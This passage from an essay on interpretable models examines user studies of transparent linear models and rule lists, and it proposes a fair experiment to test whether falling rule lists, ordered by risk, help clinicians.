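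Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw any model, and visible weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price. The effect disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

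These results separate the ability to guess a model's output from the ability to notice a bad prediction, since a person can know exactly how a model reached a figure and be less likely to question it. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition of interpretability covers only the first ability.

The results are compatible with Rudin's argument that a readable model would have exposed the x-ray network's reliance on the word "portable". People can find such a fault by studying the model, but the participants were studying apartments, and the visible weights hindered them. The weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue it.

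They tested only linear models and left rule lists to future work. A falling rule list might even make the problem worse. A doctor who stops at the first rule of the breast-mass list has looked only at the patient's age and the shape of her mass, and has had little chance to notice anything unusual about her that the list ignores. Asking doctors for their own estimate first would be an easy precaution.

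### The questions that falling order makes easier

None of these experiments compares a falling rule list with the same rules in another order. The claim that falling order makes a list easier to use still rests on the designers' argument and on counts of how many rules people would check. The checkpoint experiment supports early exits in general, but its tree was not in falling order.

Ordered lists did worst in both experiments that compared them with rule sets, but whether this contradicts the designers depends on the question people had to answer. In this table, a high-risk rule has a risk above 50%.

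| Question | With an ordinary list | With a falling list |
|---|---|---|
| What is this patient's risk? | Read down to the first match. | The same. |
| Is her risk above 50%? | Read down to the first match. | The same, but give up after the last high-risk rule. |
| Do these two facts guarantee a risk above 50%? | Find a high-risk rule that they satisfy, then make sure that no low-risk rule above it could apply. | Find a high-risk rule that they satisfy. |
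| Who has a risk above 50%? | Combine the high-risk rules, but leave out anyone who meets a low-risk rule first. | Combine the high-risk rules. |
| Whose risk is between 65% and 75%? | Find the rules in that range, but leave out anyone who meets an earlier rule outside it. | The same. |

Wang's students answered a question about arbitrary customers, like the one in the first row. Falling order makes no difference to that kind of question, so the students' poor results with an ordered list are not evidence against falling order. The results are a reason not to use any rule list, falling or not, when the job is to look up one case after another.

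The students in the experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues answered questions like those in the third and fourth rows, and they often went wrong because they forgot the earlier rules. Forgetting those rules does no harm in a falling list with a threshold, so one would expect students to do much better on these questions with falling lists, perhaps nearly as well as with rule sets. This is only a prediction, and it assumes a single outcome to rank, whereas their model covered six diseases.

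Readers of a falling list could make the mistake in the last row, because the list prints a separate risk beside each rule, which encourages them to describe the patients at each level. Describing the 69% group in the breast-mass list as "women of 60 or over with ill-defined margins" repeats the students' mistake, because the first rule already covers the women with irregular masses.

### A fair test

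A fair test would compare models that agree on the prediction for each patient. This is difficult with lists, because reordering the rules usually changes the predictions. Researchers could avoid this by writing out each rule's conditions in full, so that no patient fits more than one rule. They could then show the rules to some people from highest to lowest risk and to others in random order. Any difference in performance would come from the order.

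However, rules written out in full are longer than those in a real falling list. A second comparison should therefore test the falling list, as a doctor would receive it, against the shortest ordinary list and the shortest tree researchers can find that make the same predictions. All three should use the same layout, since columns alone saved so much time.

The participants should be nurses or doctors, because they are the intended users. They would need an invented disease, as in the study of layout, so that their medical knowledge couldn't replace reading. Each would work with one version of the model and do four tasks:

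- choose the eight patients to see first from a ward of 40
- describe in words everyone whose risk is above 50%
- give the exact risk for one patient
- find the patients who can safely go home

If the designers are right, falling order should help with the first two tasks and make little difference to the third. It might make the fourth harder, because the lowest-risk patients are at the bottom. If people did better with the falling list on all four, something other than the order would probably be the cause.

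The effect may be small. With a threshold of 50%, stopping early on the breast-mass list cuts the average number of rule checks per patient from 4.0 to 3.1. If each check takes about a second, as the experiment with aliens suggests for an extra line, that saves a little over half a minute on a ward of 40. The researchers should therefore time whole wards and also count missed patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, they would need about 100 people for each version.

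The test should also include deliberate errors in the model. The researchers could reverse an age limit in the top rule for some participants and in the bottom rule for others, then ask everyone whether the model looks right. Falling order might help people find an error in the top rule but make them more likely to miss one in the bottom rule. They could also add a patient with an alarming symptom that no rule mentions, and ask half the participants for their own judgment before showing them the model.

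Finally, some participants should have a computer that sorts the patients by predicted risk, using a black-box model if necessary. No paper method is likely to work better for choosing the first eight patients. The case for the falling list would then depend on how well participants use it for the descriptions and the planted errors, or on its usefulness where there is no computer.
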